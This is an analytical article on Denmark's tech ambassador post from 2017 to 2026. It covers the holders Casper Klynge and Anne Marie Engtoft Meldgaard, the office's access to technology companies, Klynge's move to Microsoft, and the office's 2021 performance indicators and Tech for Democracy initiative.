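# Denmark's Tech Ambassador: Casper Klynge, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard and Diplomacy with Technology Companies

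## Why Denmark created the post and how it is set up

Denmark's tech ambassador represents the Danish government to technology companies and in international talks on technology. Denmark created the post in 2017 and describes itself as the first country to have one. Casper Klynge held it until early 2020. Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, whom older sources call Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, held it from 2020 until August 2026. The ambassador heads the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, a unit of the foreign ministry with staff in Copenhagen and Palo Alto, California.

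Tech diplomacy is the general name for a government's dealings with technology companies, and with other governments about technology. The Danish ministry calls its programme TechPlomacy. Cyber diplomacy is narrower and usually means talks between states about the security of computer networks. Digital diplomacy often just means diplomats using social media.

### An ambassador with no host government

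An ordinary ambassador works within rules that states made for one another. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a 1961 treaty that nearly every state has joined, lists an embassy's tasks: representing the sending state, protecting its interests and citizens, negotiating with the host government, reporting home on conditions in the country and promoting friendly relations. The host must approve an ambassador before they can start, a routine step called *agrément*. In June 2026, the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) nominated 33 ambassadors, whose appointments would become formal once the host countries had agreed, where this was required (*High Representative Kaja Kallas announces new EU Ambassador nominations*, 2026). An accredited ambassador then has legal immunity and can contact a foreign ministry whose staff expect to hear from them.

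Very little of this applies to a company. Google has no foreign ministry, gives no *agrément* and cannot grant immunity. Any diplomatic status the Danish staff in California hold comes from the United States government. No treaty obliges a company to receive the ambassador or to reply. Technology companies did not ask for an ambassador, so the usual ways for a government to show displeasure, such as recalling one, mean little to them.

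The part of the job that needs no one's formal consent has two sides, which the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes in *The TechPlomacy Approach*. The office puts concerns and questions from Danish authorities to the companies, "like all other embassies", and tries to influence where technology is going. It also works on the international agenda through alliances and multilateral bodies. Talking to other governments about technology is familiar diplomacy on a newer subject, but dealing with companies is an experiment, and Klynge described it as one. In an interview carried in Business Insider's *The worlds first national technology ambassador is heading to Silicon Valley*, he said that Denmark would continue traditional diplomacy while it found out what relationship a state can have with big technology companies. Denmark planned a channel to the companies that would benefit them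 too, which was necessary because they were free to ignore it.

### The 2017 decision

Anders Samuelsen, then foreign minister, announced the post in late January 2017 at a Copenhagen conference on the future of diplomacy (USC Center on Public Diplomacy, *digital ambassador*). He said that companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries" (The Local, *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role*, 2017). Journalists took up the comparison, and the headline of Vanian's *Denmark to Appoint a ‘Silicon Valley Ambassador’* (2017) described Denmark as acting as if tech were its own country.

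In his own article for HuffPost, Samuelsen made a broader and more modest case. The ambassador would lead a programme to make technology a priority across the foreign service, with money at headquarters and abroad. Samuelsen's list of counterparts included Google, Facebook, Apple and Alibaba, but also start-ups in Shenzhen, universities, civil society groups and cities. He expected Denmark to disagree with the companies on some things, as it does with foreign governments, and saw that as a reason to talk to them.

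Samuelsen gave two reasons for the programme. The first was that Denmark could not approach technology "in a black box", by which he seems to have meant in isolation from what was happening abroad. The second was that Denmark had something to offer, since the European Commission's 2016 index of digital economies ranked it first, which he counted as soft power. He acknowledged that too many Danish companies had not digitised, that the country needed more IT specialists, and that its e-trade balance was negative. He wanted Danish embassies to supply information for policy at home, on subjects from drones and data protection to health care and transport.

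He said the purpose was to learn more about developments in which Denmark had vital interests, and to use Danish strengths to promote Danish interests and values. Samuelsen remarked that this is the purpose of diplomacy in general. An ambassador can hardly fail at it, because it doesn't include a specific result to achieve. The ministry didn't publish its first strategy for the work until 2021.

Samuelsen also pointed to companies whose market value exceeded the gross domestic product (GDP) of most nations. The comparison is loose, since market value is the price of a firm's expected future profits and GDP is one year's output. The argument does not depend on it, because Facebook's decisions about what Danes may post affect Denmark regardless of the company's share price.

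The ministry later put the case more systematically. *The TechPlomacy Approach*, which dates from Jeppe Kofod's time as foreign minister (2019 to 2022), gives three reasons:

- Technology is changing society, and quickly. The ministry's examples include automation and jobs, social media and elections, connected devices and cyber security, and digital business models that tax systems do not fit.
- The companies behind these changes have economic and political power that matches or surpasses that of nation states, while policy-makers struggle to keep up.
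- Technology is shaping geopolitics. AI has become a field of competition between powers, and countries quarrel over who builds their 5G mobile networks.

If technology is changing society, the government needs expertise, but a good department in Copenhagen could supply much of it. If technology shapes geopolitics, security policy has to take account of it, but Denmark could do that through NATO and its existing embassies. Only the claim about corporate power calls for an ambassador to companies, and it is the most open to dispute of the three reasons. Companies have no territory or army, and they are subject to the law wherever they operate. Sending them an ambassador may even raise their standing. In its 2024 *Strategy for Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, the ministry partly addressed this worry by maintaining that making the rules for technology remains a political responsibility, however influential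 the companies are. On that view, the ambassador informs the rule-makers and presses Denmark's case but does not bargain with companies over what the law should be.

### Setting up the office

Denmark gave the ambassador a global mandate, though it could have limited the post to relations with the companies around San Francisco, as a consulate might. The ministry expected the ambassador to visit other technology hubs often and to keep in touch with people in Denmark. A global mandate makes sense because the large companies make decisions for the whole world at once, some of them are Chinese, and much of the law that binds them in Denmark comes from Brussels. But the work was too broad for a small team to do all of it well. The mandate covered security, cyber, development aid, exports and investment, and the ministry's list of daily topics ran from online terrorism and digital taxation to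 self-driving cars and CRISPR, a method of editing genes.

A mandate this wide also combines two jobs that can conflict, because a diplomat who is courting a company's next investment has a reason to go easy on it. Samuelsen mentioned with some pride that several of the world's biggest IT companies had decided to build facilities in Denmark. The unit's place in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs eases the problem a little. The organisation chart issued on 5 August 2026 lists the unit, TECH, with the foreign policy units, including Security Policy and Economic Security, while export promotion and Invest in Denmark come under a different state secretary. TECH was already in the foreign policy group on the ministry's chart of January 2024.

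Silicon Valley was the obvious base for an ambassador to technology companies because their headquarters are there, along with the investors and researchers Samuelsen wanted to hear from. But California is nine hours behind Copenhagen, where the ministries that are supposed to use the ambassador's reports are based. Meldgaard began her term in Silicon Valley and later announced, in the ministry's *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, that her own office would move to Copenhagen while the Californian one stayed open. The announcement is undated, but it mentions the EU's new office in San Francisco, which opened in September 2022, so the move probably came around then or soon after. Meldgaard acknowledged that Silicon Valley was still the centre of much new technology, especially AI, but the reason for moving was the work to be done in Europe and with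 the rest of the world.

Beijing was at first a third base. Within about a year of Meldgaard's appointment, Hoxer, who worked for the ambassador in China, told the Australian outlet FST Government that Meldgaard had representatives inside the Danish embassy there. The reason was presumably that Alibaba and the start-ups of Shenzhen could not be reached from Palo Alto. The ministry's *Contact* page lists only Palo Alto and Copenhagen, while its *Team* page still names Beijing. *The TechPlomacy Approach* already referred to two time zones under Kofod, so the ministry may never have counted the people in the embassy as a separate office. It is unclear when and why the ministry gave Beijing up. It does not seem to have explained the change publicly, and attributing it to rivalry between the United States and China would be a guess.

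The size of the office's staff is also hard to establish. In *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, the ministry describes a team of career diplomats, tech specialists, security professionals and policy experts, but gives no headcount or budget.

Klynge was a career diplomat, serving as ambassador to Indonesia when Samuelsen chose him. He could be expected to know how to write a report that a ministry would act on, and whom to call if it didn't. Meldgaard came from outside the diplomatic service. According to the ministry's *Meet the Ambassador*, she had been at the World Economic Forum in Geneva since 2017, where she worked to bring technology companies, governments and civil society together on the responsible spread of new technology. Before that she had been a political adviser in the Danish parliament and had co-founded an innovation house for student entrepreneurs. She therefore understood the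 companies' perspective better than most diplomats do, though she came from an organisation that large companies pay to belong to. At 33 she was the youngest ambassador in Danish history (Wenande, 2020, *Denmark to get new tech ambassador*).

The ministry could combine different kinds of experience within the office. Meldgaard's deputy, Ditte Bjerregaard, had joined the foreign ministry in 2007 and had worked on export control, investment screening and the Arctic. Louise Lund Henneberg, who became acting head of the unit in 2026, is also a career diplomat and had been posted to Denmark's EU representation, according to V2 Security's *Louise Lund Henneberg*. Having an outsider at the top and career diplomats directly below seems sensible, because the ambassador has to be credible in both Palo Alto and Copenhagen.

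### Who has held the post

- 26 May 2017: the ministry names Klynge as the first ambassador.
- Early 2020: Klynge leaves and joins Microsoft, which raises a conflict-of-interest question, since it is one of the companies the post exists to deal with.
- August 2020: the government announces Meldgaard as his successor. ScandAsia carried a notice of 25 August from the Danish embassy in China introducing her. Hoxer dated her appointment to October, so the post had no permanent holder for most of the year in which the pandemic moved much of working life online.
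- August 2026: Meldgaard leaves to become chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish company that grew out of research at the Niels Bohr Institute and works on light-based quantum technology. Computerworld's *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er* (2026), published on 7 September, puts her start three weeks earlier.
- 21 August 2026: Henneberg appears as acting head of the unit on the ministry's new chart. On that date the unit had no permanent head.

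Bjerregaard also served as acting ambassador for a time during Meldgaard's term. IDSF's *Speaker Profile*, from a security conference in Vienna, gives her that title after two years as deputy, and the OECD's page *Ditte Bjerregaard* does the same. Both are undated. By 2026, a conference page from Tekna, a Norwegian professional association, listed her as deputy again, with three years in the unit's leadership, which suggests she was acting ambassador in about 2024 or 2025.

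### Similar posts elsewhere

Buckup and Canazza (2023) at the World Economic Forum counted about 20 formal or acting tech ambassadors by February 2023. When Meldgaard spoke to Euronews Next in 2024, 63 countries had some kind of presence in Silicon Valley. Many of these are consulates or innovation centres that mainly help their countries' companies find money and customers, whereas the Danish post has a political mandate.

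Other governments defined the job differently. Australia had an ambassador for cyber affairs in January 2017, some months before Denmark named Klynge, so Denmark's claim to be first rests on the post's dealings with companies, not its rank or general subject. The United States followed in 2022 with an ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy, whose main counterparts were other governments. In 2020 Britain made its consul general in San Francisco its technology envoy to the United States, a role close to the local mandate that Denmark turned down. For the companies, the more important difference is with the EU's office in San Francisco, which represents the institutions that write and enforce much of the law they must follow in Europe, including in Denmark.

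Diplo (2023), a foundation that trains diplomats and has studied the San Francisco Bay Area since 2018, lists Bengaluru, Barcelona, Beijing and Geneva as other hubs of tech diplomacy. Denmark and Australia lead a network of cyber and tech ambassadors, and more than 30 countries attend an annual retreat.

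## Getting access to technology companies and raising concerns with them

The office's daily work usually starts when a Danish ministry or the police want something from a technology company, or want to know what it is planning. The office tries to reach someone at the company who can answer, which Klynge found much harder than he had expected. It then raises the matter and reports the reply to Copenhagen. If the company does not act, the office looks for other governments with the same complaint.

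### From a ministry's question to a company's answer

The office collects some of the ministries' questions through staff they have lent it. These officials come from the ministries for business, higher education and science, and climate and energy, according to the Office of the Danish Tech Ambassador's *Danish Government Partners*. They know what their ministries want to ask and who there will read the answers. On security, the office works with the justice and defence ministries, the police and the intelligence agencies. Requests from all of them went to Klynge's small team, which in May 2018 had roughly a dozen people in Silicon Valley, four in Copenhagen and three in Beijing, according to The Washington Diplomat's *Denmark’s First-Ever Ambassador to Silicon Valley Tackles Promise and Pitfalls* (2018).

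Next, the office has to find someone senior enough to change something, or with enough technical knowledge to explain it. Large companies employ government-affairs staff to receive diplomats, but a polite meeting with these staff may settle nothing. Meldgaard recalled in the Office of the Danish Tech Ambassador's *Updating diplomacy* that it takes time to build a network and reach the right level at a headquarters. She thought the effort was well worth it when a government has a specific problem involving a big company. She also found that companies differ from each other as much as countries do. Their business models, cultures and maturity vary, so an approach that works with one may not work with another.

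The ambassador can't order a company to do anything. Klynge described his mandate in GovInsider's *Meet the world’s first Tech Ambassador* as "to disagree, to convince, and to express concern". Meldgaard's advice was to offer the companies something useful, and she believed that they really wanted to understand what worries governments. A diplomat can, for example, explain why a Danish ministry is angry or what the EU is likely to do about it. The office also cooperates with companies on projects. It worked with the climate ministry, the World Economic Forum and Silicon Valley companies on how public infrastructure could use and share data from connected devices.

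The office reports home by diplomatic cable, as an embassy does, and through social media and video. Klynge compared it to a "clearinghouse or forward operating base" that looks at what the industry will produce in the coming decade. To show why early warning matters, he cited Uber, which had entered a market that was unprepared for how it operated. Reporting can succeed even when a company concedes nothing. Meldgaard said that her unit regularly contributed to Danish technology policy and had made other ministries more aware of the security side of technology. This is her own assessment, and the ministries that received the reports would be better placed to judge.

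Klynge wanted the support of other governments from early on because he did not think Denmark could prevail alone. "We'll never win the fight with the big tech companies", he said in VentureBeat's *Tech giants, small countries, and the future of techplomacy* (2019), and so he wanted more countries around the table, as well as more companies willing to accept responsibility. In April 2019 he and his Australian colleague brought envoys from more than 20 countries to San Francisco and took them by bus to meetings with companies including Microsoft, Facebook, Apple, Google and the security firm Symantec. A company that can put off one small country for months has more reason to meet 20 together. The envoys wanted to hear how the industry saw cyber threats and to give it a joint message about its responsibilities. Klynge described the trip in *Dansk diplomati efter den teknologiske revolution*,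 an interview with Rubin and Bojesen (2019) for the Danish journal *Udenrigs*.

Klynge and two colleagues, Mikael Ekman and Nikolaj Juncher Waedegaard, wrote an article on the initiative in *The Hague Journal of Diplomacy*. Their main recommendation, as given in the abstract in Leiden University's *Volume 15 (2020)*, was to form new coalitions that include industry as well as governments and institutions.

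### How the companies received Klynge

When Klynge first visited Google's headquarters, he and his deputy left off their ties to look casual, and the Google employee who met them wore shorts, flip-flops and an old Metallica T-shirt. A more serious difficulty was that the two sides did not agree on what the meeting was for. Klynge, who called the mission "an embassy startup", told the Internet Health Report that they had no common understanding of what an embassy is or what an ambassador is supposed to do.

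By the summer of 2018, about eight months after he arrived, Klynge was openly frustrated. In the Mountain View Voice article *Denmark’s ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice*, he said that companies were not used to an ambassador knocking on their door and that some had been very difficult to reach. He had taken care not to come across as a regulator, but this had not helped much. He said that his public language had changed as a result, "because in the beginning we were playing nice". He saw big differences between the companies but would not name the worst. He named Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, as an executive who was accessible and willing to work on the industry's problems in public.

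A year later he gave more detail about the refusals but still named no companies. Some companies had been open and cooperative from the first day. At one of the largest in Silicon Valley, he waited nine months for a meeting with an executive, even though he had several concrete matters to raise that the Danish government considered high priorities. He told Rubin and Bojesen that the arrogance of some executives had shaken him at times, and he called the delay a real democratic problem.

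That may be too strong, since a company that turns down a diplomat still has to obey Danish law and answer to Danish courts. But the law then required little on many of the subjects Denmark wanted to discuss, such as how a platform handles false stories before an election. On those subjects, a government that can't get a meeting has few other ways to influence the company.

A 2019 *New York Times* profile of Klynge gave VentureBeat's interviewer the idea that his job was to treat the companies like superpowers, and Klynge agreed. Asked what had changed in Silicon Valley in two years, he laughed and said "not enough", then added that words like "governance" and "regulation" caused less nausea than before among some executives and investors. He credited this change to scandals, above all the one involving Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly obtained the data of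 up to 87 million Facebook users. He thought that without pressure from governments, the media, civil society and perhaps employees, "we won't win this battle".

Wenande reports that Klynge, on leaving the post, indicated to the newspaper *Politiken* that he had found it difficult to have meaningful discussions with the companies. The Danish Institute for International Studies went further in its policy brief *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, writing that the companies did not want diplomatic relations at all and that the lack of access to their leaders harmed Denmark's ambitions. The institute advised Meldgaard's team to stop relying on conversations with Silicon Valley leaders to change how companies behave. It suggested working through the EU, the UN and Denmark's existing aid partnerships, and paying for research and journalism that document the harm technology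 does.

DIIS probably underrates the value of an established network. Klynge spent much of his term building one from nothing, and Meldgaard, who inherited it, was more positive about access than he had been. But she gave no example of a problem that access had solved, so the most concrete public evidence is still the nine-month wait, which counts against the method.

### Terrorist content, elections and data protection

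Denmark asked the social media companies what they were doing to keep terrorist content off their platforms. In September 2019 it also joined the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments by governments and companies that New Zealand and France launched after a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch that March. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter had already signed in May, so Danish membership can't explain their decision. Some big companies had also been volunteering for talks on terrorist material as early as 2017, when Klynge had barely started.

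According to the Office of the Danish Tech Ambassador, Danish authorities have in urgent cases asked the ambassador to raise specific concerns with social media companies. These requests are a better candidate for a Danish success, because if a company removes a particular video within hours of a call from the ambassador, the call is a likely cause. The office does not say what the cases were, which companies it contacted or how they responded. There may be good security reasons for withholding these details, but a yearly count of requests and outcomes would reveal little about individual cases.

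Klynge also raised election interference in meetings with companies. He asked how they were limiting the misuse of their platforms for disinformation, and told them the government expected them to do everything in their power to protect democratic institutions. He was also talking to several companies about deepfakes, which are video or audio faked with AI, because he feared their effect in the run-up to an election. He said the work often called for banging on the table.

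By May 2018 Facebook had announced measures of the kind Denmark wanted. It would require buyers of political advertising to disclose their identities, label the advertisements, and assign thousands more people to check posts and remove fake accounts. But Facebook made the announcement during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, around the time Mark Zuckerberg was testifying to the US Congress. Those pressures were far greater than any a Danish diplomat could apply, and Klynge's own account of what moved the companies supports the view that they mattered more than Danish diplomacy.

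The companies also complained to the ambassador about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data and allows heavy fines. Klynge told Rubin and Bojesen that if he had a krone for every telling-off he had received about it, he would be fairly wealthy. The companies whose business depended on data objected most. About a year and a half later, he found companies and venture capital firms more understanding of the rules, and California had passed a similar law.

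GDPR changed what the companies did because it was binding, and it would have done so without a Danish office in Palo Alto. The office could explain the law and listen to objections. In the month GDPR took effect, Klynge told The Washington Diplomat that Denmark favoured a light touch and did not want to overregulate. That was probably useful to companies that feared stricter rules from Brussels, and it shows how an office set up to raise Danish concerns with the industry also passes the industry's concerns back to Denmark.

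None of the three cases shows a company changing its conduct because the Danish ambassador asked. The office may still have had an effect, since diplomats often get results by keeping quiet about them and several governments were pressing for the same things at once. At least in the urgent cases, the office could have kept a record that would show whether it had an effect.

### Whether the post flatters the companies

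Rubin and Bojesen raised the best-known objection to Klynge's role with him. They suggested that by doing his job, he publicly acknowledged that private firms hold political power, and so placed them on a level with states and, to some extent, with elected governments. They asked how this affected the symbolic value of diplomacy.

Klynge said that he sometimes met this criticism and that it overlooked how enormously influential the companies had become, whether anyone liked it or not. Denmark could look away or talk to them, he said, and it talked to them to regain some democratic influence over technology. The aim was not to give them the status of nation states, which he said they are not and never will be. He added that diplomacy is essentially a way of discussing hard questions, especially where the parties disagree.

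This is a good defence of talking to companies, but it doesn't explain why the person who does it should be called an ambassador. Ministers and regulators regularly talk to companies without giving them special rank. Klynge's language also encouraged the criticism. He said in 2018 that Denmark was trying to treat the companies in a way comparable to a bilateral relationship with a country, and he defended having an embassy to an industry that might be more influential than many countries. He also complained that some companies believed they stood above governments, but giving them an ambassador is unlikely to change that belief.

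Some scholars accept the comparison between technology companies and states more readily. In *Studying Tech Diplomacy*, Bjola and Kornprobst (2025) hold that expertise makes technology companies more powerful than most states, and they include encounters with companies in their definition of tech diplomacy. On this view, the ambassador only recognises a status that the companies already have.

The companies' behavior is evidence against the objection, at least in its practical form. One company kept an ambassador waiting for nine months, which it probably would not have done if it had seen an ambassador as a valuable mark of rank. The title seems to have mattered more to other governments and to journalists, whose attention Klynge thought he could turn directly into foreign-policy influence. The symbolic harm is harder to judge, and it would grow if companies began to use the relationship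 to claim a role in making law.

The other common criticism is that the post mainly promotes investment under a grander name. This has some basis, since the original mandate included exports and investment, and Klynge told GovInsider in 2017 that he hoped to encourage start-ups to set up in Denmark. Klynge replied that the commercial side took up "only 5 or 10 percent" of his time.

That is his own estimate, but the subjects he raised in interviews over two years are overwhelmingly political, so "mainly" looks wrong. DIIS complained more narrowly that Denmark had mixed political pushback with commercial efforts for Danish companies. The estimate doesn't resolve this, because the two jobs conflict however the ambassador divides the hours.

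### Klynge's move to Microsoft

On 17 January 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that Klynge would become its vice president for European government affairs, based in Brussels. He would run the company's European lobbying and public policy work and report to Brad Smith, the executive he had praised as accessible 18 months earlier. He left the Danish post at the end of February and started at Microsoft on 1 March, with no waiting period. For about six weeks, he remained Denmark's ambassador to the technology industry while publicly due to join one of its largest companies. It is unclear when he and Microsoft began to discuss the job, or whether he handed over matters that concerned the company.

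Nothing in the public record shows that Klynge did Microsoft any favours, and the case against his move there does not depend on his having done so. Smith's reputation for dealing with governments long predated Klynge's praise. But Klynge knew which questions Danish ministries were asking and how the governments on that bus in April 2019 coordinated their positions. Microsoft's competitors may also have told him things in confidence. Companies deciding whether to be frank with the next ambassador have to consider that the ambassador may later work for a rival. Danish officials may look back and wonder whether the company that helped them most was also the one most likely to hire the ambassador.

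Klynge presented his move to Microsoft as a continuation of his work. In the company's announcement, he said that bringing industry and governments closer together had been among the most important work of his career, and he praised Microsoft for defending democratic values. Four months into the job, he wrote in *New crew, (almost) same mission* that his mission was almost the same, but from a different angle. He wrote that he used to help governments understand the industry and was now helping Microsoft "understand and support European priorities".

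The difference between the two jobs matters a good deal, because an ambassador answers to an elected government and a vice president answers to the company. In May 2021 Klynge and a Microsoft lawyer, Rima Alaily, signed a post on Microsoft's blog supporting new EU rules for "gatekeepers", the largest digital platforms. Fourteen months after leaving the Danish government's service, he was publicly arguing a company's position on a law that Denmark was negotiating as a member state. The episode would have been more awkward if Microsoft had opposed the rules.

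When the government named Meldgaard to succeed Klynge, Foreign Minister Kofod called for a new strategy and a "tech version 2.0" with clearer goals, which suggests that he was not satisfied with the first version. In the remarks that Wenande reports, Kofod discussed the future of the post but not Klynge's new employer.

Klynge worked at Microsoft from March 2020 to December 2022, according to The Org's *Casper Klynge*. He then joined the Danish Chamber of Commerce, according to the OECD's *Casper Klynge*.

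A government setting up a similar post could deal with most of this in the terms of appointment, by requiring the ambassador to disclose job talks at once, hand that company's business to a deputy until the talks end, and wait some months before working for any company the office deals with. People who know the industry well may refuse the job, though, if a long wait would shut them out of the industry afterwards. Meldgaard's move to Sparrow Quantum in 2026 raises a milder form of the same question, since the company is small and Danish but works in a field that the 2024 strategy made a priority for her office.

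## Setting goals and measuring results

The ministry's 2021 strategy gave Kofod the clearer goals he had asked for by setting 21 key performance indicators (KPIs), which are targets for the office to report against. The office's results are hard to show, partly because so much of its work is private. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Denmark and the organisation International Media Support brought together Ukrainian officials, civil society groups and large technology companies in private to discuss Russian disinformation. *KPI 19*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, covers who met but not what any company did afterwards, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the meetings were useful.

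When something does change, several governments have usually been asking for it. One result reported in the office's *KPI 2* is that Denmark contributed "insights and perspectives" to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's two big laws on online platforms. Every other member state also had a say in those laws, and nobody could isolate Denmark's influence. Companies rarely explain why they changed course and have little reason to credit a diplomat. Comparing Denmark with other countries doesn't help much either, since Diplo found in 2023 that neither academics nor diplomats had an established definition of tech diplomacy.

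### The 2021 strategy and its critics

The strategy ran from 2021 to 2023 and had three themes: the industry's responsibility to society, democracy and human rights, and security. According to Digital Watch's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021), the ministry wanted companies to take responsibility in proportion to their size and impact, and wanted citizens and parliaments to have more say over technology. The tone was sharper than in 2017, when Samuelsen emphasized learning from the industry and what Denmark had to offer. The ministry also promised a tech council to advise the ambassador, but the office did not mention one in its published results.

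Eight of the indicators concerned responsibility, seven democracy and six security. In the Office of the Danish Tech Ambassador's article on her lessons from the job, Meldgaard wrote that the indicators were public to show Danes and others "the difference we seek to make". Critics could also hold her to the indicators, which they could not do with the aims of 2017.

In its policy brief, published after the strategy came out, the research institute DIIS also criticised the ambitions of the early years as far too broad and beyond the reach of a foreign service. It distinguished between Denmark's sphere of interest and its sphere of influence. Cyber regulation and deterrence, for example, matter to Denmark, but DIIS thought Denmark could probably do little about them.

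As a remedy, DIIS proposed that Denmark focus on the inequalities that technology makes worse. Its examples included facial recognition that fails people of colour more often, hiring software that marks down women and automated welfare systems that punish poor parents. DIIS argued that this focus would build on Denmark's strengths in development aid. It also wanted Denmark to support EU reform of digital taxation.

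DIIS acknowledged that, with the strategy, the ministry had already given the word TechPlomacy less prominence, become more critical of the companies and put social responsibility, democracy and safety at the centre. DIIS did not expect the new tone to isolate Denmark, because opinion elsewhere had turned against the companies after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

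The distinction between interest and influence is a useful test when setting goals for such a post, but DIIS's own priority may not pass it. Denmark has no more control over how a Californian company trains its hiring software than over cyber security. DIIS admitted that inequality was a monumental challenge and suggested breaking it into parts. The ministry did not narrow its work to one subject, and its indicators ranged from export opportunities to the monitoring of genocide.

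### What the office reported for 2021 to 2023

The office published a results page for each indicator. Only one of the 21 directly requires companies to change what they do: the office was to achieve "concrete changes in conduct" in at least five cases that Danish authorities had raised. In the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *KPI 3*, it lists three:

- Google made Greenlandic and Faroese standardised languages in its Play Store, after the office had worked with the company on it.
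- The office put TikTok in immediate contact with Danish stakeholders to limit the spread of footage of a Danish football star's heart attack, evidently Christian Eriksen's collapse at the European Championship in 2021. TikTok's algorithm had been recommending the footage until then.
- Apple approved CoronaPas, the Danish government's Covid app, for its App Store, and the office says that it helped to speed up the approval.

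These are changes in company behaviour, and they are better evidence for the value of access than Klynge's or Meldgaard's general statements about it. But the changes are small. Apple and Google had little reason to refuse, and none of the three cases affects how a company makes its money, which was the subject of the strategy's sharper language. The office does not explain why it lists only three cases, though others may be confidential. The three would be more convincing if the office said when the Danish authority asked, when the company acted, and how long other countries waited for the same thing.

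The indicator on exports and investment had a target of ten specific cases, and the office's *KPI 4* lists one that an outsider could check. Atom Computing, an American quantum computing company, met Denmark's digitisation minister on a programme that the office had arranged, and later set up its European offices in Copenhagen. Denmark's strength in quantum research and the staff of Invest in Denmark probably also contributed to that decision. The other entries describe activities rather than company decisions, such as coordinating with trade colleagues and using Danish businesses as examples in speeches, though one of the businesses named, Klarna, is Swedish.

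The office promised to send home at least ten reports or analyses a year and, according to its *KPI 6*, produced about 20. This figure measures only activity. The office calls the reports "pivotal" to Danish digital policy but doesn't cite any decision that they changed.

The most substantial change by governments concerns the EU. The target was only to deliver policy proposals for an EU foreign policy on technology. The office's *KPI 9* reports a much larger result: Denmark led the work of establishing EU digital diplomacy, won the support of all 27 member states and so brought about the EU's office in Silicon Valley. The member states did adopt the policy in July 2022, and it included the decision to open the office. But the claim that Denmark led the work is its own, and the other 26 member states would have to be asked how much would have happened without it.

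The UN Human Rights Council is a similar case. The target there was to help put responsible technology on the agenda, and in 2021 the council adopted resolution 47/23 on human rights and new technologies, a non-binding decision by governments. The office's *KPI 15* says Denmark led the resolution, while its *Human Rights and Technology* describes Denmark as working on the subject there with a core group of countries.

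The four indicators on company conduct, investment, EU policy and the Human Rights Council are the only ones under which the office identifies a specific decision by a company or by governments beyond Denmark's own. It reports activities, including new forums and partnerships, for 16 of the others and did not pursue the last one. A looser count would add a few indicators to the four. For example, the office contributed to a task force across Danish ministries, and it claims in its *KPI 20* that it played an active role in solving several cases in which online content threatened Danish children, but does not describe the cases.

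Even 16 overstates the variety, because some activities appear under several indicators. Tech for Democracy, the office's largest initiative of the period, appears under five. A visit to Silicon Valley by David van Weel, a NATO assistant secretary general, seems to count towards two. The office's *KPI 17* dates that visit to March 2024, after the period had ended.

Six of the 21 indicators set numerical targets, but the office shows that it met the target only for the reports. Given the size of its network, it probably also met the target of bringing 20 countries together for security talks with the industry. Another target was a dialogue with ten European technology companies. The office's *KPI 11* says that talks have begun with leading companies across Europe, but not how many.

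To its credit, the office published two failures. It did not pursue a dialogue with Danish unions and employers about the welfare state. Its *KPI 5* attributes this to the office's work becoming more global and to others in Denmark taking up the task. The office had also promised a partnership to monitor digitally driven violence, including potential genocide, but its *KPI 12* admits that no coalition covers genocide and that "we have not yet had the impact that was envisioned".

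### Tech for Democracy, the retreat and the white paper

Denmark launched Tech for Democracy at a conference in November 2021, as its main contribution to the US government's Summit for Democracy. Governments, companies and civil society groups signed the Copenhagen Pledge, a political commitment to make digital technology work for democracy and human rights. *Tech for Democracy*, by Fejerskov, Pejstrup and Tjalve, counts 202 signatories, including 98 civil society organisations, 65 companies and other private organisations, 33 national governments and 13 academic institutions. These categories add up to 209, perhaps because some signatories chose more than one.

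The pledge was a questionnaire in which each signatory set its own commitments, choosing the areas it would work on and explaining how. Fejerskov and his co-authors recommended that the initiative mobilise the signatories, publicise them and hold them accountable, which suggests that nobody was yet doing so seriously.

During the "Year of Action" that followed, ten coalitions did most of the practical work. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Action coalition on responsible technology* describes one that included the telecoms companies Ericsson and Telia and a UN human rights project. That coalition aimed to improve how companies check whether their technology harms people's rights. The ten coalitions produced analyses, tools and contributions to policy, but the office does not report that any company changed a product as a result.

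Fejerskov and two colleagues interviewed more than thirty participants and officials, and found that Tech for Democracy had created new partnerships and strengthened Denmark's position internationally. Timing and planning had been a problem, and participants thought the initiative must not end just as it was about to take off. The study is not quite independent because the ministry commissioned it, although Fejerskov works at DIIS and is one of the two experts listed on DIIS's critical policy brief. The researchers also say that the study is not a formal evaluation of the initiative's effects.

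The ministry regards the second Summit for Democracy in 2023 as the culmination of Tech for Democracy, but part of the initiative continued elsewhere. According to the office's *KPI 13*, one coalition became a task force on trustworthy information in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 38 governments, and Denmark leads it with the Netherlands and the Wikimedia Foundation. The government also set aside 300 million kroner for a follow-up from 2023 to 2026, the Digital Democracy Initiative. Its programme document, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *Digital Democracy Initiative* (2022), directs the support to local civil society groups working under restrictive conditions in the global south. The follow-up is the most tangible result of Tech for Democracy and is close to what DIIS had recommended, though it reaches activists rather than the companies.

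The annual Cyber and Tech Retreat grew out of the visit that Klynge and his Australian colleague organised in 2019. Academics now attend alongside ambassadors and companies, and the office's *KPI 10* records that Denmark formalised the ambassadors' network in 2022. Members agree that governments should treat dealing with the industry as a core part of foreign policy, but the office describes no obligation on them or their host companies. But the retreat has lasted, and it has practical uses. The office took other countries' diplomats to meet social media platforms and, according to its *KPI 21*, has immediately connected foreign colleagues with platform executives during emergencies in their own countries.

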